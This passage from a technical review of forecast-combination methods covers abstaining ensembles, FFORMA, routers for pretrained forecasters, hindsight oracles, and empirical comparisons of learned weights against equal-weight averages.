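ADE's committee always contains half the pool, so if 40 of 50 forecasters become unreliable, 15 of them are still included. *Arbitrated Dynamic Ensemble with Abstaining for Time-Series Forecasting on Data Streams* (2019) changes this rule in a version called STREAMING-ADE. A data stream is a series whose observations keep arriving, and the process behind it can change or return to an earlier state. STREAMING-ADE monitors each forecaster with models that learn from its past performance, and poor forecasters abstain from the current forecast.

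The paper tests two abstaining rules on real and synthetic series, one with a threshold and one with random selection. With a threshold, the committee can shrink to the ten working forecasters and grow again when the others recover. On a day that is hard to forecast, every forecaster's error may exceed a fixed threshold, which would leave the committee empty. Setting the threshold relative to the best forecaster's error avoids this.

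### Adjusting past errors for drift

Abstaining removes bad forecasters but doesn't help an arbiter whose training data come from conditions that no longer hold. Chatterjee, Paul and colleagues (2020), in *Drift-Adjusted And Arbitrated Ensemble Framework For Time Series Forecasting*, tried to make the old data resemble the new. Their method works on segments of equal length:

1. Test whether the mean of a past segment differs from the mean of the latest one.
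2. If it does, find positive weights for the past segment's values that average one and bring its mean as close as possible to the latest mean.
3. Train each forecaster on the adjusted segment and record its percentage error one step ahead.
4. For each forecaster, fit a regression tree that predicts this error from the segment's quantiles.
5. Predict the errors for the latest segment and turn them into weights with the softmax function.

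Suppose a past segment contains daily orders of 90, 100 and 110, and orders now average 104. Weights of 0.4, 1 and 1.6 raise the segment's mean from 100 to (36 + 100 + 176)/3 = 104. Weights that average one can't raise the mean above 110, so the adjustment can't follow a series that has moved outside its old range. The printed algorithm also trains the forecasters on the weighted values themselves, here 36, 100 and 176, which vary far more than the original orders.

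Chatterjee and colleagues at WalmartLabs combined ARIMA, a Bayesian structural model and a neural network. The adjustment improved accuracy over ADE substantially on daily orders from a retail store and marginally on a synthetic series. They attribute the smaller gain to the synthetic series' much larger shifts in mean, which need extreme weights and more data.

Two series provide little evidence, and the error measure adds some doubt. Chatterjee and colleagues added a constant to every value to hide the real order numbers. This keeps the shape of the series but shrinks all the percentage errors, which makes the softmax weights more equal.

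### FFORMA: learning weights from many series

A short series gives each arbiter too few past errors to learn from. FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging) avoids this problem by learning from many series at once. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2018) report that it beat a simple combination and the most popular individual methods, and came second in the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series.

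In *Methodology*, Montero-Manso (2018) describes the competition entry. He held out the end of each series and applied nine methods to the rest, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a small neural network and a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle. He recorded each method's error on the held-out part and calculated 42 features of the series, such as its length, autocorrelation, and strength of trend and seasonality. The features and errors of each series form one row of the training table, so a short history no longer limits the number of rows.

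Boosted trees take the features and output one number per method, and the softmax function turns these numbers into weights. Each series gets one set of weights, used at every step ahead. The weights for prediction intervals instead differ by step ahead but are the same for every series.

**What the trees minimise.** The paper's abstract gives the goal as the lowest average loss from the weighted combination. The training objective in the competition entry is simpler. If Lᵢ is method i's error on a series and wᵢ its weight, the loss for that series is

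Σ wᵢ Lᵢ

The objective is the weighted average of the methods' separate errors, which generally differs from the error of the combined forecast. The program file *ensemble_classifier.R* contains the same objective and describes the result as a "method-selecting ensemble". The error here is M4's measure, which averages two scaled errors, one of them MASE.

The slope of this loss with respect to the trees' output for method i is

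wᵢ (Lᵢ − Σ wⱼ Lⱼ)

A method therefore gains weight when its error is below the current weighted average. Adding 5 to every method's error doesn't affect this comparison, so when a series is hard for all the methods, the trees learn only from the differences between them. ADE's arbiters also have to model the shared difficulty.

FFORMA also responds to the size of the differences between the forecasters' errors, which ADE's rescaling ignores. When the weights start out equal, errors of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.04 push the outputs apart one hundredth as strongly as errors of 2, 3, 4 and 6.

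### When training on the combined forecast gives different weights

Suppose that, for series with certain features, method A has an expected error of 0.90 and method B has 0.92. FFORMA's expected loss is 0.92 − 0.02w, where w is the weight on A, which is lowest at w = 1. With unlimited data and flexibility, FFORMA would therefore always select the method with the lowest expected error. Perfect arbiters would lead to the same choice if a rule then picked the method with the lowest predicted error.

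In practice the weights stay spread out because boosting stops early. Montero-Manso used 94 rounds and chose settings that did slightly worse in cross-validation but were less prone to overfitting.

Training on the error of the combined forecast accounts for individual errors that cancel. For squared error, the identity from the opening section shows exactly how this differs from an objective like FFORMA's, which includes the average of the separate errors but omits the term for disagreement between the forecasts.

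Suppose three forecasters have equal weights and errors of +3, +4 and −5 on one row. Their average absolute error is 4, and the combined forecast is 0.67 too high. The table shows which way each objective moves the weights when both use absolute error.

| Forecaster | Error | Weighted average of separate errors | Error of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | Weight rises | Weight falls |
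| B | +4 | No change | Weight falls |
| C | −5 | Weight falls | Weight rises |

Errors may cancel by luck on a single row, but over many rows the cancellation reflects the correlation between them. Suppose A and B have error variances of 4 and a correlation of 0.9, while C has a variance of 4.4 and errors uncorrelated with theirs. Minimizing the weighted average of their separate errors puts no weight on C, and the combined forecast then has an error variance between 3.8 and 4, depending on how A and B share the weight. Minimizing the error of the combined forecast instead gives A, B and C weights of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, and the variance falls to 2.04.

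The two objectives agree when combining can't help, as in the opening section's example at a correlation of 0.67. When they disagree, training on the combined loss can produce more accurate forecasts, but the model also has to learn which errors cancel on which kinds of series. Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore error covariances when data are limited supports the simpler objective.

The later R package *FFORMA* averages the models' forecasts by default but can select one model instead. Averaging seems to help. According to *FRANS* (2022), which replaced the 42 features with 16 learned by a neural network, FFORMA was 10% more accurate than selecting one model, and removing any one method reduced accuracy by less than 1%.

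### Other targets for the second model

*FFORMPP* (2019) is closer to arbitration. It uses a single Bayesian regression to predict all the models' errors jointly from the features of a series, then ranks the models by those predictions. It builds on FFORMS, an earlier method that used a random forest to predict only which model would be best.

Vaiciukynas, Kontrimas and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble*, used one random forest to rank 22 methods and another to decide how many to combine. They could then weight the chosen methods in proportion to the reciprocal of their rank, so three methods would get weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. This approach varies the number of methods, which ADE fixes, and is simpler than learning every weight.

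On 12,561 microeconomic series from M4, the weighted version had an average symmetric percentage error of 9.21%, against 11.05% for the theta method, a standard statistical benchmark. A good average is harder to beat than a single method, and Vaiciukynas and colleagues also report lower errors than Comb, M4's simple combination benchmark, for every data type and horizon.

### TimeFuse: new weights for each input window

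FFORMA gives each series one set of weights, although the series' behaviour may change over time. TimeFuse, the system in *Breaking Silos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), calculates weights for each input window, the stretch of recent values that the forecasters receive. It describes the window with 24 features, including its skewness, rate of change, dominant frequency and, when there are several variables, the correlations between them.

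A single linear layer turns the features into one score per forecaster, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights. With 24 features and 14 forecasters, the layer has 24 × 14 = 336 coefficients. Liu and colleagues found that more complex layers did no better, and that the 24 features did as well as a standard set of 165.

TimeFuse minimises the error of the combined forecast, so it can favour combinations in which the forecasters' errors cancel. It uses the Huber loss, which grows linearly, not quadratically, for large errors, to prevent one wild forecast from dominating the fit. The training rows come from validation data that the base forecasters were not trained on, and they can be drawn from several datasets at once.

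TimeFuse beat the best single model on up to 95.1% of test samples, but this percentage doesn't show how large the improvements were. A plain average can also beat the best single model on most samples when the models are similarly accurate and their errors differ.

Liu and colleagues motivate the method by counting how often each of 14 models was the most accurate on a test sample. None came first on more than 23.2% of samples, and even the weakest came first on some. But 14 equally good models would each come first about 7% of the time by chance, so such a count can't show that a model has a speciality.

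### Choosing among pretrained forecasters

Pretrained forecasters let a user collect the past forecasts these methods need without refitting the base models for every fold. Much of the recent work uses GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 tasks, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency and horizon.

*TimeRouter* (Ning, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) picks one model or an ensemble for each series. It uses four pretrained models: Chronos-2, FlowState, PatchTST-FM and Sundial. For each model, boosted trees estimate the probability that it is the best of the four on a given series. The trees use 305 inputs, including features of the series, each model's error on the last part of the known history, and a shortened copy of each model's forecast.

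The router then scales the four scores to sum to one. It uses the top model only if that model's score leads the next by at least 0.12 and the forecasts differ enough for the choice to matter. Otherwise it averages the forecasts with inverse-error weights. For example, scores of 0.40, 0.31, 0.17 and 0.12 give a lead of 0.09, so the router would average the forecasts.

A classifier trained to predict the best model doesn't account for how much better that model is. Suppose model A's error is 0.01 lower than model B's on 60% of similar series and 0.10 higher on the other 40%. The classifier would favour A, although A's average error is 0.034 higher. FFORMA's objective would favour B because it uses the size of the errors.

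The score in the next table is MASE divided by that of a seasonal repeat, averaged geometrically over the 97 tasks.

| Forecaster or version | Score |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, the best single model | 0.6978 |
| TimeRouter | 0.6765 |
| TimeRouter, always using the top model | 0.6778 |
| TimeRouter with logistic regression instead of boosted trees | 0.6836 |
| TimeRouter without Chronos-2 in the pool | 0.6876 |
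| TimeRouter with only Chronos-2 and Sundial | 0.6847 |

TimeRouter's score is 3% lower, and therefore better, than Chronos-2's. The fallback to the ensemble contributed only 0.0013 of that improvement. It improved the score by 0.0090 on long horizons and slightly worsened it on short ones. The main comparisons don't include a version that always uses the ensemble, so they don't show how much the classifiers add to plain inverse-error weighting.

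Routing takes about 10 milliseconds per series, and training the trees for a pool of 20 models took about 110 seconds. TSOrchestra, which uses a fine-tuned language model to manage the combination, scored 0.6768. Ning and colleagues put the routing time of a similar system, MoiraiAgent, at 473 milliseconds.

In **TW3Cast**, Thierry and Rochet (2026) recorded their choices for each of the 97 tasks in a table, which they froze before looking at the test data. They made these choices by testing candidates on 100 to 600 windows per task from the end of the training data. The candidates included public pretrained models and specialists, which are copies of those models trained further on data for the task and similar ones.

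| What the table serves | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 16 |
| Equal-weight blend with at least one specialist | 32 |
| Equal-weight blend of public models only | 22 |
| Winner of a tournament between candidates | 27 |

A specialist enters the table only if it beats the tournament's choice on the past windows. The tournament has rules to avoid choosing models that won by luck. A candidate trained on the same series has misleadingly low past errors, so it must be at least 12% better than the public models. If a blend of the two largest models comes within 5% of the winner, the blend replaces it. Thierry and Rochet tested such rules by applying them to older windows and scoring the resulting choices on recent ones.

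On September 14, 2026, TW3Cast ranked third of 130 entries, with an average rank of 19.4 across the tasks. The best public model in its pool averaged 33.8, and using the tournament on every task averaged 38.0. On 69 of the 70 tasks outside the tournament, the table's choice beat the tournament's, but the median improvement in MASE was only 2.0%. Many entries have similar errors, so a small improvement can move a system up many places.

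TW3Cast uses past data to choose the members of each blend and then averages them equally, as the subset rule of Elliott and Liao does. A frozen table can't react to a series whose behavior changes, and Thierry and Rochet acknowledge that an abrupt change between the training and test periods would make their method fail. TW3Cast also checks each window and switches models only after a clear failure on recent data.

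### Synapse: arbitration without arbiters

In *SYNAPSE*, a paper from Google and Pennsylvania State University, Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call their method arbitration but train no second model. Synapse weights six pretrained forecasters by the inverse of their recent errors. It measures those errors with the CRPS, a score for a whole forecast distribution that equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. It then draws 1,500 samples from the six distributions in proportion to the weights and takes the quantiles of the pooled samples as its forecast.

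Synapse updates its weights at each step of the forecast horizon, although no outcomes are available yet. It treats the median of its combined forecast as the actual outcome for that step, uses this value to update the window of recent errors, drops the oldest entry and recalculates the weights. Once the number of steps exceeds the window length, none of the errors in the window are based on real outcomes.

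Suppose three models with equal weights predict medians of 100, 102 and 110, and the combined median is 102. Synapse then scores the models as if 102 had happened, so the third loses weight. If the actual value is 110, the only correct model has less influence over the later steps. Das and colleagues recognise this risk of confirmation bias. The distance penalty of Su and colleagues similarly takes weight from forecasts far from the others.

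The table gives MASE on GIFT-Eval.

| Method | Short horizon | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai2, the best single model overall | 0.695 | 0.759 | 0.789 | 0.728 |
| Mean of the six | 0.727 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.771 |
| Median of the six | 0.707 | 0.767 | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| Synapse | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.756 | 0.719 |

Synapse's error is 1.2% lower than the best single model's, but slightly higher at short horizons. The mean and median are weak baselines because three of the six models are older versions of Moirai with MASEs between 0.875 and 0.946. A simple average of the three better models would have been a harder test.

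With uniform weights, Synapse's MASE was 0.738, so pooling the samples accounts for more than half of the improvement over the median ensemble. The changing weights lowered it by a further 0.019. They helped most on web and cloud data, where MASE fell from 0.737 to 0.690, and made almost no difference on sales and nature data. This comparison removes the recent-error weights and the simulated outcomes together, so it doesn't show whether treating the median as the truth helps or whether the recent-error weights alone produce the whole gain.

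Synapse remains competitive as a component. A system that combines it with STRIDE, a pretrained forecaster further trained on reasoning, led the GIFT-Eval ranking in which TW3Cast came third.

### Why a hindsight oracle overstates the possible gain

Das and colleagues also computed an oracle, which picks in hindsight the model closest to the outcome at each time step. It beat every real model by a wide margin, and they took the gap as a measure of what better arbitration could achieve. Synapse gave its highest weight to the oracle's choice 23.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random pick from six models.

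Chance can account for most of such a gap. Suppose six forecasters are equally good in all conditions, and their errors are normal with the same variance and the same correlation between every pair. The plain average is then the best possible combination. The table shows how much the oracle and the average each reduce expected absolute error relative to a single forecaster.

| Correlation between errors | Reduction by the oracle | Reduction by the plain average |
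|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 4% |

At a correlation of 0.8, an oracle would reduce the error by 55%, but no real method could reduce it by more than 9%. The oracle does better because it picks whichever forecaster happened to be lucky. A selector that has only past data can't tell which forecaster will be lucky next, so picking one at each step doesn't reduce the error at all.

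An oracle that picks the best model at each time step can switch often even when the models' skill doesn't change. With six equally good forecasters and errors that are independent over time, it would switch on 83% of time steps. Das and colleagues found that the oracle switched on about half of the time steps for transport and web data, so that switching isn't evidence of changing skill.

The oracle also tends to pick extreme forecasts. If six models predict between 100 and 106 and the outcome is 112, it picks the highest forecast, even if that forecast comes from the model that is usually worst. This may be why the oracle often picked Moirai-small, the weakest model in the pool. It would also explain why the model closest to the ensemble's median was the best one only 10.7% of the time, less often than a random pick would be.

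The oracle also isn't a true lower limit on error, because it can't average forecasts. If two forecasts miss by +3 and −4, the oracle's error is 3 and the plain average's is 0.5. Thierry and Rochet compared TW3Cast with a less extreme oracle, which chose the best public model in the pool for each whole task. Its blends and specialists helped TW3Cast get a lower MASE than this oracle on 37 of the 97 tasks, but it was more than 10% worse on 30.

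Other attempts to close such gaps have recovered part of them or none:

- *The Complexity Router* (2026) decides which series to send to a large pretrained model and which to a cheaper model trained on the dataset. A substantial gap to the oracle remained, which the paper attributes to the limits of its four simple features.
- *How Much Computation Does Every Forecast Need?* (2026) uses a selector to decide which parts of a pretrained forecaster to skip for each input. With features from inside the network, the selector recovered 29.5% of the gap between the best fixed choice and the oracle, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 46%. Handcrafted features made the choice worse, and accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was mostly close to chance.
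- *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (2026) is about predicting which students will drop out of online courses. The best single model was right 76.2% of the time and the oracle 82.5%, but every learned selector scored between 74% and 77%.

One can better estimate the available gain by picking the best model on earlier windows and measuring its advantage on later ones, as Thierry and Rochet did for their selection rules. Luck in the earlier windows doesn't carry over, so a real selector could use any advantage that remains.

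## Learned combiners compared with fixed rules

Several studies have compared learned combiners with fixed rules on the same base forecasts, and their results conflict. Learned weights beat the plain average by about 15 to 20% in one study but gained nothing in another. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how much past data the studies had for estimating each weight and in how good the averaged forecasters were.

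### Weights shared across many series

Bosch and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison, testing 33 combiners on 50 datasets. The datasets held about 90,000 series and 110 million observations from electricity meters, taxis, shops, disease surveillance and other sources. Every combiner used the same 11 base forecasters: three statistical models, five neural networks, two boosted-tree models and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt.

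Of the 33 combiners, 31 work directly on the base forecasts. They are the mean, the median, selection of a single model, three formulas that turn past errors into weights, three versions of greedy selection, 18 linear models and four nonlinear ones. The other two are multi-layer stacking and a version of it that uses only the one of its 14 combiners that did best on the last validation window.

The table gives errors relative to the median of the base forecasts, averaged geometrically over the datasets, so 0.95 means an error 5% below the median's. The error is MASE for point forecasts and an average over nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 for quantile forecasts. For the last column, Bosch and colleagues left out the five best base forecasters and combined the other six.

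| Combiner | Quantile forecasts | Datasets won (quantile) | Point forecasts | Quantile forecasts, six weaker forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Single model with the lowest past error | 1.001 | 9 | 1.026 | 1.058 |
| Error-weighted average | 0.963 | 3 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 4 | 0.975 | 0.990 |
| Linear weights | 0.947 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
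| Nonlinear combiner | 1.011 | 4 | 1.033 | 1.002 |
| Best combiner on the last window | 0.973 | 1 | 0.967 | 0.982 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 20 | 0.954 | 0.947 |

Linear weights lowered the error by 5.3% for quantile forecasts and 2.5% for point forecasts, and greedy selection did almost as well. The nonlinear combiners did worse than the median. Using only the model with the best past performance was no better than the median on average, because it does badly when that choice is wrong. It still won nine datasets, more than any method except multi-layer stacking.

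Multi-layer stacking had an average quantile error only 0.2% lower than linear weights, and it added about 12 minutes of training on a typical dataset, compared with 11 seconds for linear weights. But it performed best on 20 datasets, while linear weights did so on three, and its average error for point forecasts was about 2% lower.

The benchmark by Bosch and colleagues is limited by its single random seed and by testing each method on only one window per series. For ERCOT, that window covers 24 hours of eight series, yet it has the same weight in the averages as the 32,436 monthly series from M4.

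They also picked each category's representative method after seeing the test results, which favours categories with many entries. If chance moved each variant's average error by 0.5%, the best of 18 equally good linear models would look about 0.9% better than it is, and the best of three error-weighting formulas about 0.4% better. That could explain part of the gap between 0.963 and 0.947, but probably not all of it. Multi-layer stacking did not have this advantage, because Bosch and colleagues fixed its 14 combiners in advance.

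The linear models in the table have positive weights that sum to one. Versions whose weights were positive but didn't have to sum to one ranked lower. The list of 33 includes no method with a ridge penalty and no arbitrated ensemble, so the benchmark supports constrained linear stacking but doesn't test the other two learned approaches.

A second large test, Cawood and van Zyl's *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022), also pooled many series. It combined five forecasts for each of M4's 100,000 series. Four came from statistical methods and the fifth from ES-RNN, the mix of exponential smoothing and a neural network that won the competition.

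Their combiners included FFORMA and a version that uses only the model FFORMA weights most heavily. They also tried neural stacking, in which a network predicts the outcome from the five forecasts and features of the series. They split the series into ten groups and tested on each group after training on the other nine, then repeated this with five different splits. The table gives M4's error measure, where 1 is the error from repeating the last seasonally adjusted value. The number of series is in brackets.

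| Method | Hourly (414) | Daily (4,227) | Weekly (359) | Monthly (48,000) | Yearly (23,000) | Quarterly (24,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-RNN alone | 0.440 | 1.046 | 0.864 | 0.836 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| Plain average | 0.847 | 0.985 | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.804 | 0.856 |
| Neural stacking | 1.427 | 0.927 | 0.810 | 0.833 | 0.771 | 0.838 |
| FFORMA, one model | 0.427 | 0.984 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.745 | 0.826 |
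| FFORMA, weighted | 0.415 | 0.983 | 0.725 | 0.800 | 0.732 | 0.816 |

On the three large groups, FFORMA's error was 5% to 9% lower than the plain average's. Neural stacking beat the average on five groups, but its error was 68% higher on the hourly series. Cawood and van Zyl attribute this partly to the small number of hourly series and the 48-step horizon. The network also had more than 50,000 coefficients to fit, but a network of the same size beat the average on the weekly series, of which there are even fewer.

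On the daily series, the five forecasters were about equally good, and FFORMA only matched the plain average. Neural stacking's average error was 6% lower, but its median error was only 1.5% lower, so much of the gain came from a minority of series.

These gains are probably overstated. Cawood and van Zyl reused the forecasts that teams had submitted to M4, which cover only the competition's test period. Their combiners therefore learned from other series' outcomes in that period, which a real forecaster would not yet have.

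### One series at a time

Gastinger, Nicolas and colleagues (2021), in *A study on Ensemble Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, treated each series separately, so a stacking model could learn only from that series' own history. They used 16,471 series: 9,668 from the M4 competition, 2,997 product sales series from M5, 2,039 from M3 and 1,767 from a US economic database. The nine base forecasters included ARIMA, a small neural network and a method that repeats the last value. They tested 54 ensemble configurations, including equal weights, error-based formulas, greedy selection, FFORMA, and stacking with linear regression, a random forest or boosted trees.

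The group of methods with the best average ranks used only equal weights or weights from formulas, with no trained model to combine the forecasts. The best average rank, about 23, came from an equally weighted average of exponential smoothing, ARIMA, theta and TBATS (which handles several seasonal cycles at once). Even this method was often far from first, and the worst method's average rank was about 47.

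An ensemble had the lowest error on 71.3% of the series, which Gastinger and colleagues count as evidence that ensembles help. But 54 of the 63 methods were ensembles, so if every method had been equally likely to win, an ensemble would have won on about 86% of the series. The expected share is lower than that because many of the ensembles were similar to one another. The three methods with the most wins were all base forecasters.

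Wins and average ranks differ because an average of several forecasts is seldom closest to the outcome on a particular series, but it also seldom does very badly. The four-model average with the best average rank was in the bottom quarter by number of wins.

The results also depended on the source of the data. FFORMA had the second-best average rank on M3 but the 50th-best on M5, perhaps because it was trained on M4 data. The best method on M5 was a set of boosted trees that corrected a single base forecast using extra information such as dates and prices. It did well even when the base forecast was just the last observed value, so the extra information helped more than any way of combining forecasts that lacked it.

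Gastinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to choose ensembles for each series from its features. When the classifiers chose about 11 ensembles, the best of them had an average rank of about 7.5, but a user can't know in advance which one that will be. When they chose fewer than two, the average rank was above 25, no better than always using the four-model average.

Dudek (2025), in *Combining Forecasts using Meta-Learning*, also trained combiners separately for each series, but with much more history per series, and got the opposite result. The data were hourly electricity loads in 35 European countries. Sixteen base forecasters learned from 2006–2017 and forecast 2018. Dudek then picked 100 hours per country from the second half of 2018 and trained a new combiner for each of those hours on the forecasts and outcomes since 1 January, at least 4,300 hours of data.

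| Method | Average percentage error | Squared error relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Best base forecaster | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Mean of all 16 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Median of all 16 | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| Linear regression | 1.63 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network | 1.59 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 1.54 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 1.52 | 0.55 |

Every learned combiner beat the mean, the median and the best base forecaster. Linear regression's percentage error was 15% lower than the mean's, and the random forest's was 20% lower. With only 100 test hours per country, most differences within a single country were not statistically significant. The random forest was significantly better than another method in 33 of 245 comparisons and never significantly worse.

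The nonlinear methods' lead over linear regression is less certain, because Dudek reports each method with the settings that did best on the test hours. This choice matters most for the neural networks and nearest neighbours, and least for the random forest, which used default settings and was not very sensitive to the amount of training data.

The combiners also used more recent data than the base forecasters, which forecast a day at a time. The combiners trained on outcomes up to one hour before the hour they forecast. If a country's demand is running above forecast at 5 pm, it is probably still above forecast at 6 pm, and a flexible combiner trained on the last few hours can learn this pattern. An operator who must commit to a forecast the day before couldn't use that information. Linear regression on thousands of hours gains very little from the latest one, so its 15% is the safer figure.

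Dudek writes that Gastinger and colleagues found stacking to be the best method on their 16,000 series, but they report the opposite in their own results section.

### Choosing models from a few weeks of scores

The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths from independent teams, up to four weeks ahead. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* (Becker, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) used the hub's forecasts for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France on 52 dates from March 2021 to March 2022. The baseline was the median of all available models. The study scored forecasts with the weighted interval score, which rewards forecast ranges that are narrow and still contain the outcome as often as they should.

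One experiment compared median ensembles of every size, built from the models that had forecast often enough. Larger ensembles were more accurate on average and varied less. Most of the gain came between two and four models. Ensembles that mixed different kinds of model were not clearly better than those of a single kind.

In the other experiment, Becker and colleagues tried to improve on the full median by selecting models. At each date they took the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the past four weeks and combined them by mean or median, with equal weights or weights inversely proportional to the scores. Averaged over the countries, the errors usually stayed close to those of the full median. For deaths, they were more often larger than smaller. The clearest exception was for cases in Poland, which the researchers think may be due to chance. Weighting the chosen models by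 their scores helped slightly.

Learning was difficult here because four weeks of one-week and two-week forecasts give at most seven known scores per model, and the course of the epidemic kept changing. Some smaller ensembles beat the full median, but only when chosen in hindsight. Becker and colleagues say their pool contained no clearly poor models or near-copies, so selection had little to remove. They advise organisers to collect around four to six models and take the unweighted median.

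In *Optimizing Disease Outbreak Forecast Ensembles*, Fox, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles of influenza and COVID-19 forecasts need more than three models for robust accuracy, and that further models add less and less. Results for trained weights are mixed. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) tested a more sophisticated weighting scheme on US data. According to Becker and colleagues, it improved forecasts of deaths but not cases.

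### Dropping poor forecasters and fitting finer weights

A learned combiner can beat equal weights by excluding bad forecasters. A fixed rule can exclude them too, so only the gain that remains after they are removed is due to learning.

Bosch and colleagues' error-weighted average helps to separate the two, because the formula that worked best is close to a rule for dropping models. It rescales the past errors Lᵢ to sum to one and makes the weights proportional to exp(1/Lᵢ). If ten forecasters are equally accurate and an eleventh has twice their error, equal weights give the eleventh 9% of the weight, inverse-error weights give it 5%, and this formula gives it 0.02%. If the eleventh's error is only 10% higher than the others', the formula gives it 3.5%.

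In Cawood and van Zyl's test, the comparable step is FFORMA's choice of one model per series, which is learned but involves no averaging. The table shows how much each method reduced the error relative to equal weights (the median for Bosch and colleagues, the mean for Cawood and van Zyl).

| Test | Favouring good forecasters | Learned weights | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch and colleagues, quantile forecasts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 1.6 |
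| Same, six weaker forecasters | 0.6% | 2.2% | 1.6 |
| Same, point forecasts, all 11 forecasters | 1.1% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| Cawood and van Zyl, monthly, yearly and quarterly | 5.8% | 7.0% | 1.2 |
| Same, hourly | 49.6% | 51.0% | 1.4 |

The gain from favouring good forecasters ranges from under 1% to about 50%, depending on the pool. Learned weights add another 1 to 2 points every time. The true addition is probably a little smaller, given how Bosch and colleagues picked the linear model and how Cawood and van Zyl trained their combiners. ADE's test on 62 series fits this pattern: on 45 of them, ADE was within 1% of an equal average of the better half of its pool.

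The hourly M4 series are an extreme case. Three of the five base forecasters had errors above 1, one as high as 1.56, while ES-RNN had an error of 0.44. Averaging all five gave 0.847. Almost any method that detected the difference would have roughly halved that error.

Averaging can matter more when no model stands out, as in the *FRANS* test of FFORMA, whose pool didn't contain anything like ES-RNN.

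*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* reports a simulation on COVID-19 forecasts in which including one experimental model raised the error of small ensembles by up to 50% around December. The same model was better than average towards the end of the season, so dropping it permanently would have excluded its better forecasts.

Multi-layer stacking doesn't fit this two-way split. When Bosch and colleagues removed the five best forecasters, the gain from linear weights fell from 5.3% to 2.2%, but the gain from multi-layer stacking fell only from 5.5% to 5.3%. The nonlinear combiners did best on eight datasets with the weaker pool and four with the full one. Weak forecasters may share faults that no weighted average can correct, and multi-layer stacking can use a nonlinear combiner on the datasets where that combiner does correct them.

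### Why the results differ

| Study | Data for learning | Base forecasters | Equal-weight baseline | Effect of learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch and colleagues | Five windows, pooled over series | 11, of mixed quality | Median of all 11 | 2.5% to 5.3% lower error |
| Cawood and van Zyl | Hundreds to thousands of series, pooled | 5, one usually the best | Mean of all 5 | 5% to 9% lower on the large groups |
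| Dudek | At least 4,300 hours of one series | 16, errors from 1.70% to 3.83% | Mean of all 16 | 15% to 20% lower |
| Gastinger and colleagues | One series, often short | 9, mostly statistical | Mean of 4 good ones | No gain in average rank |
| Becker and colleagues | Up to 7 scores per model | Varying, none clearly poor | Median of all | Little or none (formula weights only) |

The estimation penalty explains much of the table. Bosch and colleagues' smallest training table, ERCOT's, has 960 rows, so fitting ten free weights to it would add about 1% to the squared error if the rows were independent. Dudek's regression has 16 weights and an intercept, and its penalty is about 0.4% if its 4,344 hours are independent. If each day counted as one independent observation, the penalty would be about 9%, but the regression lowered the squared error by 33%.

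Gastinger and colleagues' stacking models had little data for estimating their weights. Fitting nine weights and an intercept to 40 independent rows adds about 25% to the squared error, and some of M4's yearly series have only 13 values in total. Pooling data across series would have helped, as it did for Bosch and colleagues, who also used M4.

Gastinger and colleagues' best fixed rule was also a much stronger baseline than Dudek's. They had chosen its four models in earlier experiments, which excluded the weak forecasters. Dudek's mean included Prophet, with an error of 3.83%, and four other models with errors above 2.8%. That mean was 12% worse than the best base forecaster. Dudek didn't test an average of the better half of the pool, so it isn't clear how much of the 15% gain required a regression.

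Some of the gain in Dudek's test probably came from finer weights. ANFIS was one of the least accurate of the 16 models, but it ranked second on two measures of how useful each model was to the combination. A rule based on past errors would have given it little or no weight.

In Bosch and colleagues' benchmark, linear weights gained twice as much for quantile forecasts as for point forecasts. They note that much of the earlier evidence for equal weights came from small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts. Gastinger and colleagues' study also used statistical models and point forecasts, and although it was large overall, each combiner was trained on one small dataset.

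The studies also measure success differently. Ranks ignore the size of the differences, so a method that is slightly worse on most series and much better on a few gets a poor average rank but a good average error. On Cawood and van Zyl's daily series, for example, FFORMA and the plain average had almost the same mean error, 0.983 and 0.985, but the plain average had a clearly better median error, 0.656 against 0.723.

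### No direct test of ridge, stacking and arbitration

Neither these studies nor the original experiments on each method compared ridge, stacking and arbitration on the same forecasts. The tests of ADE did not include ridge, and the ridge tests by Gaillard and Goude and by Su and colleagues did not include arbiters.

The method closest to ridge regression in Dudek's test is the small neural network. It worked best with a single hidden unit, which makes it nearly linear, and its training penalised the squared weights. Its percentage error was 1.59, compared with 1.63 for ordinary regression. But the network also trained on only the 120 past hours most similar to the hour being forecast, so the improvement may not have come from the penalty.

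Linear stacking beat nonlinear stacking in Bosch and colleagues' benchmark, but a random forest beat linear regression on Dudek's load data. Because the ranking depends on the data, ADE's results against random-forest stacking indicate little about how it would compare with linear stacking.

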